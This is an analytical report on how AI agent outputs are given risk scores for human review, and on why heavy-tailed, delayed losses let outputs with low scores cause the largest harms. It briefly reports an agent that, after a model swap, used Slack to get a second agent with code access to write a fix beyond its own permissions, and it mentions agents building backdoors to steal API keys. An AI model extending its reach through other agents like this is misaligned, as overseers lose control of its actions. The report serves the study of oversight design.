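# Heavy-tailed and delayed consequences as a limit on scoring the risk of AI outputs in advance

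## How AI outputs are scored before their consequences are known

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run code, edit files, send messages or make payments as well as produce text. Organisations that run agents at volume cannot have a person read every output before it takes effect. Many instead give each output a risk score, either a number or a grade such as low, medium or high, which is meant to rank how much harm the output could do. People check the outputs that score high, and the rest go through unread. How well this works depends on how accurately the scores predict harm before it happens.

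### From output to review

When an agent proposes an action or hands over a piece of work, software picks out features that are visible at that moment, such as the tool the agent would call or the sum it would pay. These features are *consequence proxies*, which stand in for the unknown harm. A rule, a formula or a second AI model turns the proxies into a score. The organisation flags outputs that score above a *review threshold* and holds them for a human reviewer. Unflagged outputs look routine and take effect at once. Some of them later go wrong, and the organisation can use those failures to correct the score.

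$S$ is the risk score, $t$ is the review threshold and $L$ is the loss, the harm an output eventually causes, measured in money or some other single unit. A reviewer sees the output when $S > t$. The score is assigned before the output takes effect, and so before any loss occurs. For most outputs, the loss is zero.

Most published versions of the process are simple. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* tells developers to rate each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can write data as well as read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger a pause for a further check or escalation to a person. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* gives similar advice, with three tiers in which the agent acts alone, acts and notifies an operator,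 or waits for approval.

Other systems score individual actions. Before OpenAI's coding agent Codex acts outside its sandbox, it sends the planned action and recent context to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions without interrupting the user. The second agent can also approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation, so the decision doesn't depend on the score alone. Meta's automated code review follows the same general pattern. Hard rules usually apply alongside the score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, separate from the scorer. It uses the score only to decide whether an action that the rules already permit needs extra approval or logging.

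The last step, feedback, is the least developed. OpenAI's guide advises adding guardrails as real failures turn up, but this works only for failures that have already been seen.

### What the proxies observe

Five proxies recur across these schemes, under various names.

| Proxy | What it observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Whether someone can restore the earlier state | Harm done before the restoration, and its severity |
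| Permissions | Which tools and data the agent may use | What the agent can achieve by combining them, or through other agents |
| Users affected | How many people or records the action touches directly | Everyone who depends on the thing it touches |
| Money involved | The sum in the transaction | Knock-on costs, and harms without a price |
| Size of change | How many lines, files or records the output alters | What the altered part does |

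Reversibility is often the most heavily weighted factor. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses it to organise twelve classes of action, and by that measure a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three demanding requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the prior state in full, the agent or its user must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original bytes but wiped out edits that a colleague had made in the meantime. They also assume that each tool call does what the agent asked, so their classes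 don't cover tool malfunctions.

The review of the draft ratings suggests that even assigning a reversibility label takes judgement. Sufi checked 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and agreed with 75. Sufi raised 67 of the other 73. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outside observers count. Because the only reviewer had AI help and is also an author, the review doesn't establish how accurate the labels are.

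An agent's reach can grow even when the permissions in its configuration file stay the same. Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at the AI company Anthropic, reports such a case in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026). His team had an incident-response agent that could read production logs, post in the chat service Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the team swapped in a newer model and changed nothing else. The agent found the cause of a fault, noticed that no human had arrived, and used Slack to ask another agent, which had code access, to write the fix. A person reviewed the change before it reached production, so no harm followed, but a score based on the first agent's permissions would not have changed when the model did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes the general problem that several agents can together carry out a composite action that none of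 them has the right to perform alone.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, points out that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents, so its classifier can open files in the workspace before classifying the command.

Counting users has a different problem, which is that an action's direct reach may not reflect how much others depend on what it changes. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, treats the two as separate mechanisms. *Scale* is the number of entities an action directly touches, such as one recipient or all employees. *System dependency* is how much other people and systems rely on the thing it touches. An edit to a company-wide email template touches one file, so a count of direct contacts would score it the same as an edit to someone's private draft.

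The sum in a transaction is easy to read and turn into a rule, but it is a poor measure of the possible loss. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of requiring approval for payments above a set amount. Yet a large payment to the right supplier loses nothing, while a small refund granted under a faulty rule may be repeated across thousands of customers. The size of a change to a system is an even poorer measure, since altering one line can switch off an access check. The framework recommends formal change management because small changes can have outsized effects, especially as systems grow more complex.

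### Chance, severity and expected loss

A risk score might be predicting any of three quantities. One is the chance that the output fails. Another is severity, the size of the loss if it does. Expected loss is the product of the two:

$$E[L] = P(\text{failure}) \times E[L \mid \text{failure}]$$

Suppose output A has a 10% chance of a failure that costs $100, and output B has a one-in-100,000 chance of a failure that costs $1 million. If only failures cause losses, which is not always true, both have an expected loss of $10. A score for probability rates A as much riskier, a score for severity rates B as much riskier, and a score for expected loss rates them equally. The order of review therefore depends on which quantity the designer meant the score to measure, and designers often don't say.

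The official and academic definitions of risk combine probability and severity. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists harm severity separately and defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Scores used in practice are often narrower and measure mainly severity. The "impact score" in *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates the maximum potential harm from a wrong output on a scale of 1 to 10, regardless of how likely that output is. Clinton's quick estimate, scope times severity, also describes how bad a failure would be. The four factors in OpenAI's guide (write access, reversibility, permissions and money) relate much more to how harmful a mistake would be than to whether the agent will make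 one.

A failure and a harm are different events. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorising AI systems, expresses expected loss as the product of three factors: the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm once the controls have acted, and the expected severity of that harm. An agent that issues an over-limit refund has failed, but there is no loss if a server-side check rejects the refund. Harm can also arise without a technical failure, through misuse or through a system working as intended, and the formula doesn't cover those cases. Srivastava presents the formula as an identity, not a tested forecast, and asks users to disclose heavy tails and unobserved pathways alongside it.

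For a score that goes all the way to money, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, set out a worked scheme meant for insurers. It gives each action in an agent's run a score of the form

$$r = \alpha\,(w_1 b + w_2 u + w_3 d + w_4 c)$$

Here $\alpha$ is irreversibility, $b$ is a rescaled measure of blast radius (how far the effects could spread), $u$ is uncertainty, $d$ is how late in the run the action comes, $c$ is how clearly a loss would trace back to it, and the $w$ terms are weights. Because $\alpha$ multiplies everything else, a read-only action scores zero whatever its other features. The scheme then blends the average action score with the average of the worst scores and converts the result into a probability of failure using two fitted parameters. It multiplies this probability by a severity calculated from the customer's assets. The two parameters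 can be refitted on a small set of known outcomes, which serves as the feedback step.

On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, the score reached an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A neural network trained on the raw sequences of tool calls reached 0.676. Both results are modest, and both concern only the chance of failure. There has been no comparable test of the severity predictions, because insurers have no usable history of claims for agent losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the scheme's economic labels, which suggests that they find the rules sensible but doesn't show whether the predicted losses would match real ones.

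### Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Its model Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (the action could cause substantial harm). In terms of the distinction above, this wording mainly describes severity. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the ratings.

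Most of the traffic had low risk scores. One of the riskiest clusters, in which agents built backdoors disguised as ordinary development features to steal API keys, averaged 6.0. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and autonomous cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 2.2. Claude judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The trading figure seems inconsistent with OpenAI's guide, which lists making payments among the actions that should go to a person. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, classes initiating a financial transaction as irreversible in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The inconsistency may be partly because the trades were simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether any of them went through, and it believes that many of the data thefts were security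 tests. The ratings may therefore be too high in some cases as well as too low in others.

The 0.8% is the share of calls that were irreversible, and their share of losses could be very different. If the average irreversible call caused 124 times the loss of the average reversible one, irreversible calls would account for half of all losses.

The main limitation of Anthropic's study is that it could not join calls into sequences. Claude saw each call's context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, but no rating covers a whole chain of actions. Reading a customer file and fetching a web page may each be harmless, but fetching the page after reading the file can leak the file. Waghmare and Sufi give a rough idea of how much this matters. They replayed recorded agent runs through a guard that becomes stricter about outgoing calls once the agent has read data. The guard stopped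 the relevant action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a rule that only distinguished reads from writes stopped 18. On harmless runs, the guard made 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule made 1,895. The guard stopped the 11 additional attacks because it treated a web request as a possible way to send data out, so the improvement reflects one good modelling choice tested on a few cases.

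Averaging is the other serious limit. A cluster of 1,000 calls could have a mean rating of 2.2 even if ten calls were rated 10, as long as the other 990 averaged about 2.1. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can obscure deployments at the frontier. It also drops clusters with too few calls or customers, which excludes unusual uses. It treats the ratings as comparative, so a 4 is riskier than a 2, but neither converts into a probability or a sum of money. A threshold such as $t = 5$ would therefore not correspond to any fixed loss.

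The study also has no record of what the calls later caused, so its data on nearly a million actions describe $S$ but not $L$.

### What comes between the score and the loss

Three things can make an output's score differ from its actual consequences. Losses have a *heavy tail* when extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, so a few cases can make up much of the total. A *latent defect* is a fault in accepted work that does no visible harm until a later event, called its trigger. *Delay* means the outcome arrives after people have computed the score, acted on it and judged its accuracy.

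House wiring is also scored before its consequences are known, and its losses are heavy-tailed and delayed. Most bad connections only blow a fuse, but very occasionally one burns the house down. That connection may have powered a lamp without trouble for six years, until somebody plugged in a heater. The inspector had passed the work long before the fire. The inspector's mark is $S$ and the fire is $L$, and anyone who compared marks with outcomes after the first year would have found no mistakes in the inspector's record.

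## How a few extreme losses come to dominate the total

Most of the money a city loses to bad wiring is lost in a handful of fires, so the total rises or falls each year with the size of the worst ones. How concentrated the losses are depends on how quickly the chance of a loss shrinks as its size grows.

### Exponential, heavy-tailed and Pareto losses

The exponential distribution is the usual dividing line. If losses follow one with mean $m$, the chance that a loss $L$ exceeds $x$ is

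$$P(L > x) = e^{-x/m}$$

If losses follow an exponential curve with a mean of $1,000, a loss above $10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and a loss above $100,000 effectively never happens. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, however large the curve's mean $m$ is. Formally, a loss $L$ has a heavy tail if the average of $e^{sL}$ is infinite for every positive $s$, which is the test that *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) uses.

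Most of the heavy-tailed distributions that people fit to losses are also *subexponential*. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) explains this property in terms of sums: when independent losses share a subexponential distribution, a very large sum is about as likely as a very large maximum. For large $x$,

$$P(L_1 + \dots + L_n > x) \approx P(\max(L_1, \dots, L_n) > x) \approx n\,P(L > x)$$

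The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, is subexponential. So is the Pareto distribution, which is the simplest to calculate with:

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad x \ge \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the smallest possible loss, and $\alpha$, which stood for irreversibility in the insurers' formula, is from now on the tail exponent. A loss ten times larger is $10^{\alpha}$ times rarer, which is 10 times when $\alpha$ is 1 and about 32 times when $\alpha$ is 1.5, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Real losses seldom follow the formula all the way down to $\theta$, so *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses the wider family of power-law distributions, which behave like a Pareto only for large losses.

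### Why a very large total usually comes from one loss

Suppose two independent losses add up to more than $1 million. One of them might exceed $1 million alone, or both might exceed $500,000. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and $\alpha = 1.5$, the chance that at least one exceeds $1 million is about 6 in 100,000, and the chance that both exceed $500,000 is about 8 in a billion. A loss above $1 million is nearly 8,000 times as likely as two above $500,000, because halving the threshold makes each loss only 2.8 times as likely to exceed it, and both losses must do so.

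With two exponential losses, by contrast, a particular one is exactly as likely to exceed $1 million as both are to exceed $500,000, and every split of a known total between them is equally likely. With even lighter tails, such as those of a bell curve, a large total is most likely to come from two equal losses.

The argument assumes that losses are independent. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how dependent losses can be before the single-loss rule fails, and the rule clearly fails if they are always identical. Losses from one AI model's outputs can come close to being identical. The faulty refund rule in the previous section costs little each time, but the agent may apply it to thousands of customers. An organisation can make independence more plausible by counting all losses with a common cause as one loss. The loss that dominates the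 total may then come from thousands of outputs that each cost little.

### The share held by the worst cases

Under a Pareto distribution with $\alpha$ above 1, the share of the expected total that comes from the worst fraction $p$ of losses has a short formula. The worst fraction $p$ starts at the loss $x_p$ for which $(\theta/x_p)^{\alpha} = p$, so $x_p = \theta p^{-1/\alpha}$. The losses above $x_p$ contribute

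$$\int_{x_p}^{\infty} x \cdot \frac{\alpha\,\theta^{\alpha}}{x^{\alpha+1}}\,dx = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\theta^{\alpha}\,x_p^{\,1-\alpha}$$

to the mean, and the whole mean is $\alpha\theta/(\alpha-1)$. Dividing one by the other and substituting for $x_p$ gives

$$\text{share} = p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

| Loss distribution | Worst 10% of losses | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, $\alpha = 1.1$ | 81% | 66% | 53% |
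| Pareto, $\alpha = 1.3$ | 59% | 35% | 20% |
| Pareto, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, $\alpha = 2$ | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Exponential | 33% | 6% | 0.8% |

The exponential and the Pareto with $\alpha = 2$ look almost the same if one checks only the worst tenth of losses. The difference appears among more extreme losses, where there are fewer cases to check.

The table's percentages refer to losses, and most outputs cause none. If one output in 1,000 causes a loss, the worst 1% of losses come from one output in 100,000. At $\alpha = 1.1$, those outputs would account for two thirds of the expected harm. If the power law holds only above some cut-off, the table describes only the losses above it.

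A related quantity is the *mean excess*, which is how far a loss exceeds a level $u$ on average, given that it exceeds $u$ at all. Pareto losses above $u$ follow another Pareto distribution that starts at $u$ and has the same $\alpha$. Their mean is $\alpha u/(\alpha-1)$, so

$$E[L - u \mid L > u] = \frac{u}{\alpha - 1}$$

At $\alpha = 1.5$, a loss known to exceed $1 million will exceed it by $2 million on average, and a loss known to exceed $10 million will exceed it by $20 million. If losses are instead exponential with a mean of $1,000, the mean excess is $1,000 at every threshold $u$, whether $10 or $1 million. So when tails are heavy, someone who knows that an output could do at least $1 million of damage still knows little about how much more it could do.

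### What fails at low values of alpha

A Pareto distribution has infinite variance when $\alpha$ is 2 or less. Averages from random audits then stabilize slowly, and confidence intervals based on the usual standard error formula are unreliable because the formula assumes a finite variance.

When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. We can see why by sorting losses into bands, each covering losses ten times larger than the band below. At $\alpha = 1.5$, each band adds about a third as much to the mean as the band below it, so the sum is finite, whereas at $\alpha = 0.7$ each band adds twice as much and the sum grows without limit.

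If the average loss given failure is infinite, a score that predicts expected loss can't rank outputs that have any chance of failing, because their expected losses are all infinite. When losses are added, a single business line with an infinite mean loss also gives the whole bank an infinite mean loss. Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, warned banks about the consequences for diversification and risk management.

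Even when the mean is finite, the average of a sample usually falls below it. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the share formula implies that half of the mean comes from the worst 1 in 2,048 losses. A sample of 1,000 losses has a 61% chance of containing none of these, in which case its average will typically be around half the true mean or less. Sample averages are still correct on average over many repeated samples, because the few samples that include an extreme loss overestimate the mean by a lot. But an organisation has only one history of losses to average, so its estimate will probably be too low.

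### Measured tail exponents

The figures here are all values of $\alpha$. Some papers instead report $\alpha + 1$, the exponent of the probability density, and others report $1/\alpha$, the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution, a common model for losses above a cut-off.

Cyber incidents have attracted the most attention. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) counted the personal records lost in each incident. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) measured cyber losses in money, using a database of operational losses (losses from failed processes, people or systems). An earlier version, *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015), used data containing 994 cyber incidents from 1971 to 2009. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared several databases. The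 newest estimate is in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to search insurance claims for events that hit more than one organisation.

Chen and Wang's survey reports a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli of banks' operational losses. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) gives a less extreme result for these losses. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022).

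| Study | Data and period | Method | Tail exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 losses of personal records, mainly US, 2000–2008 | Maximum likelihood above about 70,000 records | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Eling and Wirfs | Money lost in cyber incidents | Generalized Pareto above a cut-off | 0.6–0.7, as Chen and Wang report |
| Eling and colleagues | Money lost in cyber incidents since 2001, Advisen database | Regression of rank on size | Malicious 0.90 (95% interval 0.63–1.17); negligent 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
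| Eling and colleagues | Cyber losses above $100,000 since 2001, SAS database | Regression of rank on size | Malicious 0.97 (0.64–1.29); negligent 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 multi-victim cyber events, 2020–2024, sized by number of claimants | Maximum likelihood with a goodness-of-fit test | 0.74 |
| Moscadelli, in Chen and Wang | Banks' operational losses in eight business lines, Basel Committee data | Extreme value theory | 0.7–1.2 |
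| *Modelling Extremal Dependence* | Operational losses of seven event types | Generalized Pareto above a cut-off, averaged over types | 1.63 |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 IT projects completed 2002–2014, actual cost divided by estimate | Maximum likelihood with a goodness-of-fit test | 1.3 |

Most of these exponents are below 2, so infinite variance is a realistic working assumption. It is much less clear whether the mean is infinite. Six of Moscadelli's eight business lines have exponents below 1, but only two are significantly below it. In Eling and colleagues' cyber data, only one interval for money losses in the table lies wholly below 1. That interval is Advisen's for negligent incidents, and the estimate uses just the 34 largest losses. Advisen has a known financial loss for only 5,789 of 111,253 incidents. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds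 a finite expected loss from cyber incidents.

The exponent also depends on the unit used to measure losses. When Eling and colleagues counted breached records in a third database, the exponents were between 0.43 and 0.50, well below most of their figures for money. A single breach can expose millions of records, and the cost per record may fall as a breach grows. For similar reasons, Henderson and colleagues' count of claimants could overstate how heavy the tail is in money. Henderson and colleagues include the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 among their events but don't fit a separate exponent to service outages.

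Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured something slightly different, the error in cost forecasts. The median project came in on budget, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The highest ratio came from a small workflow customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The exponent of 1.3 describes projects that cost at least twice their estimate. With cut-offs between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, the exponent drops below 1, which would make the average overrun infinite, but those figures are based on fewer projects.

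They suggest that dependencies cause the heavy tail, because trouble in one component forces changes in others. In their simulation of 300 linked components, a single overrun spreading through the links produced a tail exponent of about 1.5. However, they gave one component 75 dependents and another 25, while about half had none, so some of the inequality was there from the start.

### How strong are the power-law fits?

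A power law appears as a straight line on a plot of the chance of exceeding a loss against its size, with both axes logarithmic. Many researchers used to draw a line through such a plot and read off the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a stricter procedure. The researcher picks the minimum loss above which a power law fits most closely, estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, and simulates many data sets from the fitted law. If fewer than 10% of them deviate from a power law by more than the real data do, the power law is implausible. The researcher then checks whether another distribution fits better.

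Some of the estimates are better supported than others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' project data pass the simulation test with a value of 0.27, and a direct comparison favours the power law over the lognormal. Their simulated projects score 0.07, which they accept although it fails the 10% rule. Maillart and Sornette found that a power law was enough above 70,000 records, but they compared it only with a stretched exponential, which can also have a heavy tail. Henderson and colleagues' data pass with 0.52, but the lognormal fitted slightly, though not significantly, better. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. Eling and colleagues note that Woods, Moore and Simpson got their best fit for cyber losses from a gamma distribution, which is skewed but not heavy-tailed.

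A few losses can dominate the total even if losses don't follow an exact power law. A lognormal distribution, for example, always has a finite mean and variance, but if the natural logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 2, the worst 1% of losses account for 37% of the expected total, about the same as for a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.3$.

Estimates of losses larger than any yet seen are much less reliable. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) points out that errors in the exponent can greatly change extrapolated probabilities. Eling and colleagues' interval for the exponent of malicious losses in the SAS database runs from 0.64 to 1.29, and for a loss 1,000 times the cut-off, the two ends give probabilities that differ by a factor of about 90. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in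 their data should happen every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

### Real losses have a ceiling

No loss can exceed all the money in the world, so no real loss has an infinite mean. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better and that sample averages may keep climbing as data accumulate. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be certain any real data set comes from such a model.

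A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but when $\alpha$ is below 1 the mean depends heavily on the ceiling's size. Suppose losses start at $1,000 with $\alpha = 0.7$. If no loss can exceed $1 million, the expected loss is about $24,000. If the ceiling is $1 billion, it is about $208,000. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the same increase in the ceiling raises the expected loss by only 2%, from about $2,940 to $3,000. With the heavier tail, an organisation therefore can't estimate its average loss without knowing its largest possible loss.

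The ceiling may be much lower for one organisation than for all of them together. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses of records grew roughly as the organisation's number of employees to the power 1.3. Pooled data therefore partly reflect the enormous size of a few organisations. But they also inferred that, within one organisation, a breach is about as likely to be large as small, up to that organisation's ceiling, so a small company may well lose all the records it has.

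People also react to disasters as they happen. Henderson and colleagues describe how, as news of the NotPetya malware attack spread, companies it hadn't reached began switching off their computers. Such reactions could make the largest losses rarer than a power law predicts. But people have to notice the damage in time, which is harder when it comes from a fault nobody has spotted.

### Losses caused by AI systems

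Nobody appears to have published a tail exponent for losses caused by AI systems. The insurer Allianz says in *AI Risk* that few AI-related losses have been clearly confirmed so far. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank CSIS wants a federal incident database to supply the missing figures on how often such losses happen and how large they are. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats those ratings as ordered grades from 1 to 5, which can't be used to estimate a tail exponent because they are capped and don't convert into money.

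There are theoretical reasons to expect heavy tails. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models a system whose behaviour jumps when a fluctuating parameter crosses a threshold, and works out when such jumps come with a heavy-tailed distribution of damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, gives the more practical reason that thousands of businesses rely on a few model providers, so one fault could hit many businesses at once.

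The same report estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though it calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions. It also sees signs that tails are getting heavier. It contrasts a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit alleging that false statements by Google's AI search cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Such cases are weak evidence of a change, since the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate even if the distribution stays the same. By the report's figures, incidents were roughly doubling each year, which is a fourfold increase over two years. Under a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1$, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss four times as big.

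An organisation could borrow an exponent from cyber or operational losses, but its estimate would depend largely on which one it chose. With the 1.63 from the 2019 study of operational losses, the worst 1% of losses would account for about 17% of the expected total. With 1.1 they would account for 66%, and with Henderson and colleagues' 0.74 the expected total would be infinite unless the organisation set a ceiling on the size of a loss. Without a defensible loss distribution, Srivastava advises against publishing a tail figure and proposes working through stress scenarios instead, such as the failure of a component that many systems share.

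## Why outputs with low scores can still cause the largest losses

Heavy tails alone don't make a risk score useless. If actual losses always rose with predicted ones, the few extreme losses that make up most of the total would all come from outputs with extreme scores, and reviewers would see every one of them. The problem arises when an actual loss can be far larger than predicted, and its severity depends on how often that happens to outputs that look routine.

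### Predicted loss and the prediction error factor

Suppose that an organisation can convert its risk score into a predicted loss $\hat{L}$, in money. The actual loss is then

$$L = \hat{L} \times F$$

where $F$ is the *prediction error factor*, the actual loss divided by the predicted one. For most outputs $F$ is zero, because nothing goes wrong. An output that costs $1 million after a prediction of $100 has a factor of 10,000.

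A factor can be large even when the score was correct. Output B in the first section had a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 million failure, so $10 was the correct expected loss, but if it fails, its factor is 100,000. Output A had the same expected loss, and its factor on failure is only 10. A score can therefore be right on average and still give almost no information about which outputs could be ruinous.

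Now suppose that $F$ has a power-law tail with exponent $\alpha$, and that its distribution is the same at every score. An output with predicted loss $\ell$ loses more than $x$ when $F$ exceeds $x/\ell$. For large $x$, and some constant $C$,

$$P(L > x \mid \hat{L} = \ell) \approx C\left(\frac{\ell}{x}\right)^{\alpha} = \ell^{\alpha} \times C x^{-\alpha}$$

The prediction matters only through $\ell^{\alpha}$, which doesn't depend on $x$. If one output has a hundredth of another's predicted loss, it is 1,000 times less likely to cause a catastrophe when $\alpha$ is 1.5, and 158 times less likely when $\alpha$ is 1.1. The ratio is the same for a $1 million catastrophe and a $1 billion one, so a low prediction makes catastrophes of any size less likely by the same factor but never rules them out.

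If the error is light-tailed, a low score is a much better sign that a large loss is unlikely. If $F$ were exponential with a mean of 1, an output with a predicted loss of $10,000 would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing a loss of more than $100,000. For an output with a predicted loss of $100, the chance would be $e^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero.

Averaging the power-law formula over all outputs gives a result called Breiman's lemma:

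$$P(L > x) \approx E[\hat{L}^{\alpha}] \times P(F > x)$$

*Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (Ho and Dombry, 2017) gives the conditions. The error and the prediction must be independent, and the error's tail must fall roughly as the power $\alpha$. Predicted losses must also have a lighter tail than the error, meaning that the average of $\hat{L}^{\alpha+\varepsilon}$ is finite for some small positive $\varepsilon$. If the error's tail approaches an exact power law, a finite average of $\hat{L}^{\alpha}$ is enough.

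### Which tail is heavier

The lemma is symmetric in its two factors, so it also holds with their roles swapped. Suppose that predicted losses have a power-law tail with exponent $\beta$, and that the error $F$ has a lighter tail, with a larger exponent $\alpha$. An unflagged output has a predicted loss of at most $t$, the review threshold in money, so it can lose more than $x$ only if $F$ exceeds $x/t$. The probability of that falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, faster than the overall probability of a loss above $x$, which falls as $x^{-\beta}$. The share of losses above $x$ that come from unflagged outputs therefore shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows. With $\beta = 1.2$ and $\alpha = 2$, this share falls by a factor of about six each time $x$ grows tenfold.

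If the error has the heavier tail, the unflagged share settles at a fixed level instead:

$$\frac{E[\hat{L}^{\alpha};\ \hat{L} \le t]}{E[\hat{L}^{\alpha}]}$$

The numerator counts only unflagged outputs. Each contributes little, but there are so many that together they can make up most of the sum. In that case, most catastrophes come from outputs with low scores, and this proportion stays the same if we count only larger catastrophes.

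When reviewers have time for only a few cases, a score needs to pick out the very worst ones. Bobbia and Stoev (2026), in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events*, study alarms that go off exactly as often as the extreme event happens, and define *precision* as the share of alarms that are right. As the event becomes rarer, precision tends to a limit called the tail-dependence coefficient. Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth (2018), in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions*, give a formula for this limit when predictions have the heavier tail. If every actual loss is either half or one and a half times the prediction, with equal chances, and $\beta$ is 1, the limit is 75%.

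Even for a score that looks excellent, the share of the worst losses found among the top scores can fall toward zero as both groups are narrowed to rarer extremes. Bobbia and Stoev show that this happens whenever the features and the loss have the dependence of a joint normal distribution, unless the features determine the loss completely. This includes the case where predictions and errors are lognormal and independent of each other. If the logarithms of predicted and actual loss then have a correlation of 0.9, the top 1% of scores contain 54% of the worst 1% of losses, but the top one in a million scores contain only 26% of the worst one in a million losses.

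Even so, an organisation that reviewed the top 1% of scores would catch nearly all of those one-in-a-million losses, although they would seldom have the very highest scores. Poor precision at the extremes is not enough to put catastrophes among the low scores. The error must have a heavy tail relative to the spread of predictions, and there must be many unflagged outputs.

### A worked example with 1% of outputs flagged

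Suppose that an organisation flags 1% of outputs and lets 99% through. All unflagged outputs have the same predicted loss, and all flagged outputs have a predicted loss $k$ times larger. If the error is independent of the score and has the heavier tail, the flagged share of catastrophes is

$$\frac{0.01\,k^{\alpha}}{0.01\,k^{\alpha} + 0.99}$$

| Tail exponent of the error | Flagged share if $k = 10$ | Flagged share if $k = 100$ |
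|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 11% | 62% |
| 1.3 | 17% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |

These shares count the catastrophes that would happen if nobody reviewed any outputs. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the same score would flag the outputs behind nine tenths of the catastrophes if flagged outputs really are 100 times as dangerous as the rest, but a quarter if they are only 10 times as dangerous. The flagged outputs account for half of the catastrophes when $k$ is about 21 at $\alpha = 1.5$, or about 65 at $\alpha = 1.1$.

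An organisation can't read $k$ off a scale that only ranks outputs, as Anthropic's does.

When $\alpha$ is above 1 and the error is independent of the score, the score is better at identifying catastrophes than losses in general. It is worse only when $\alpha$ is below 1. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that scores miss catastrophes in particular. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $k = 100$, the unflagged outputs account for half of the expected loss but only 9% of catastrophes. With $k = 10$, they account for 91% of the expected loss and 76% of catastrophes.

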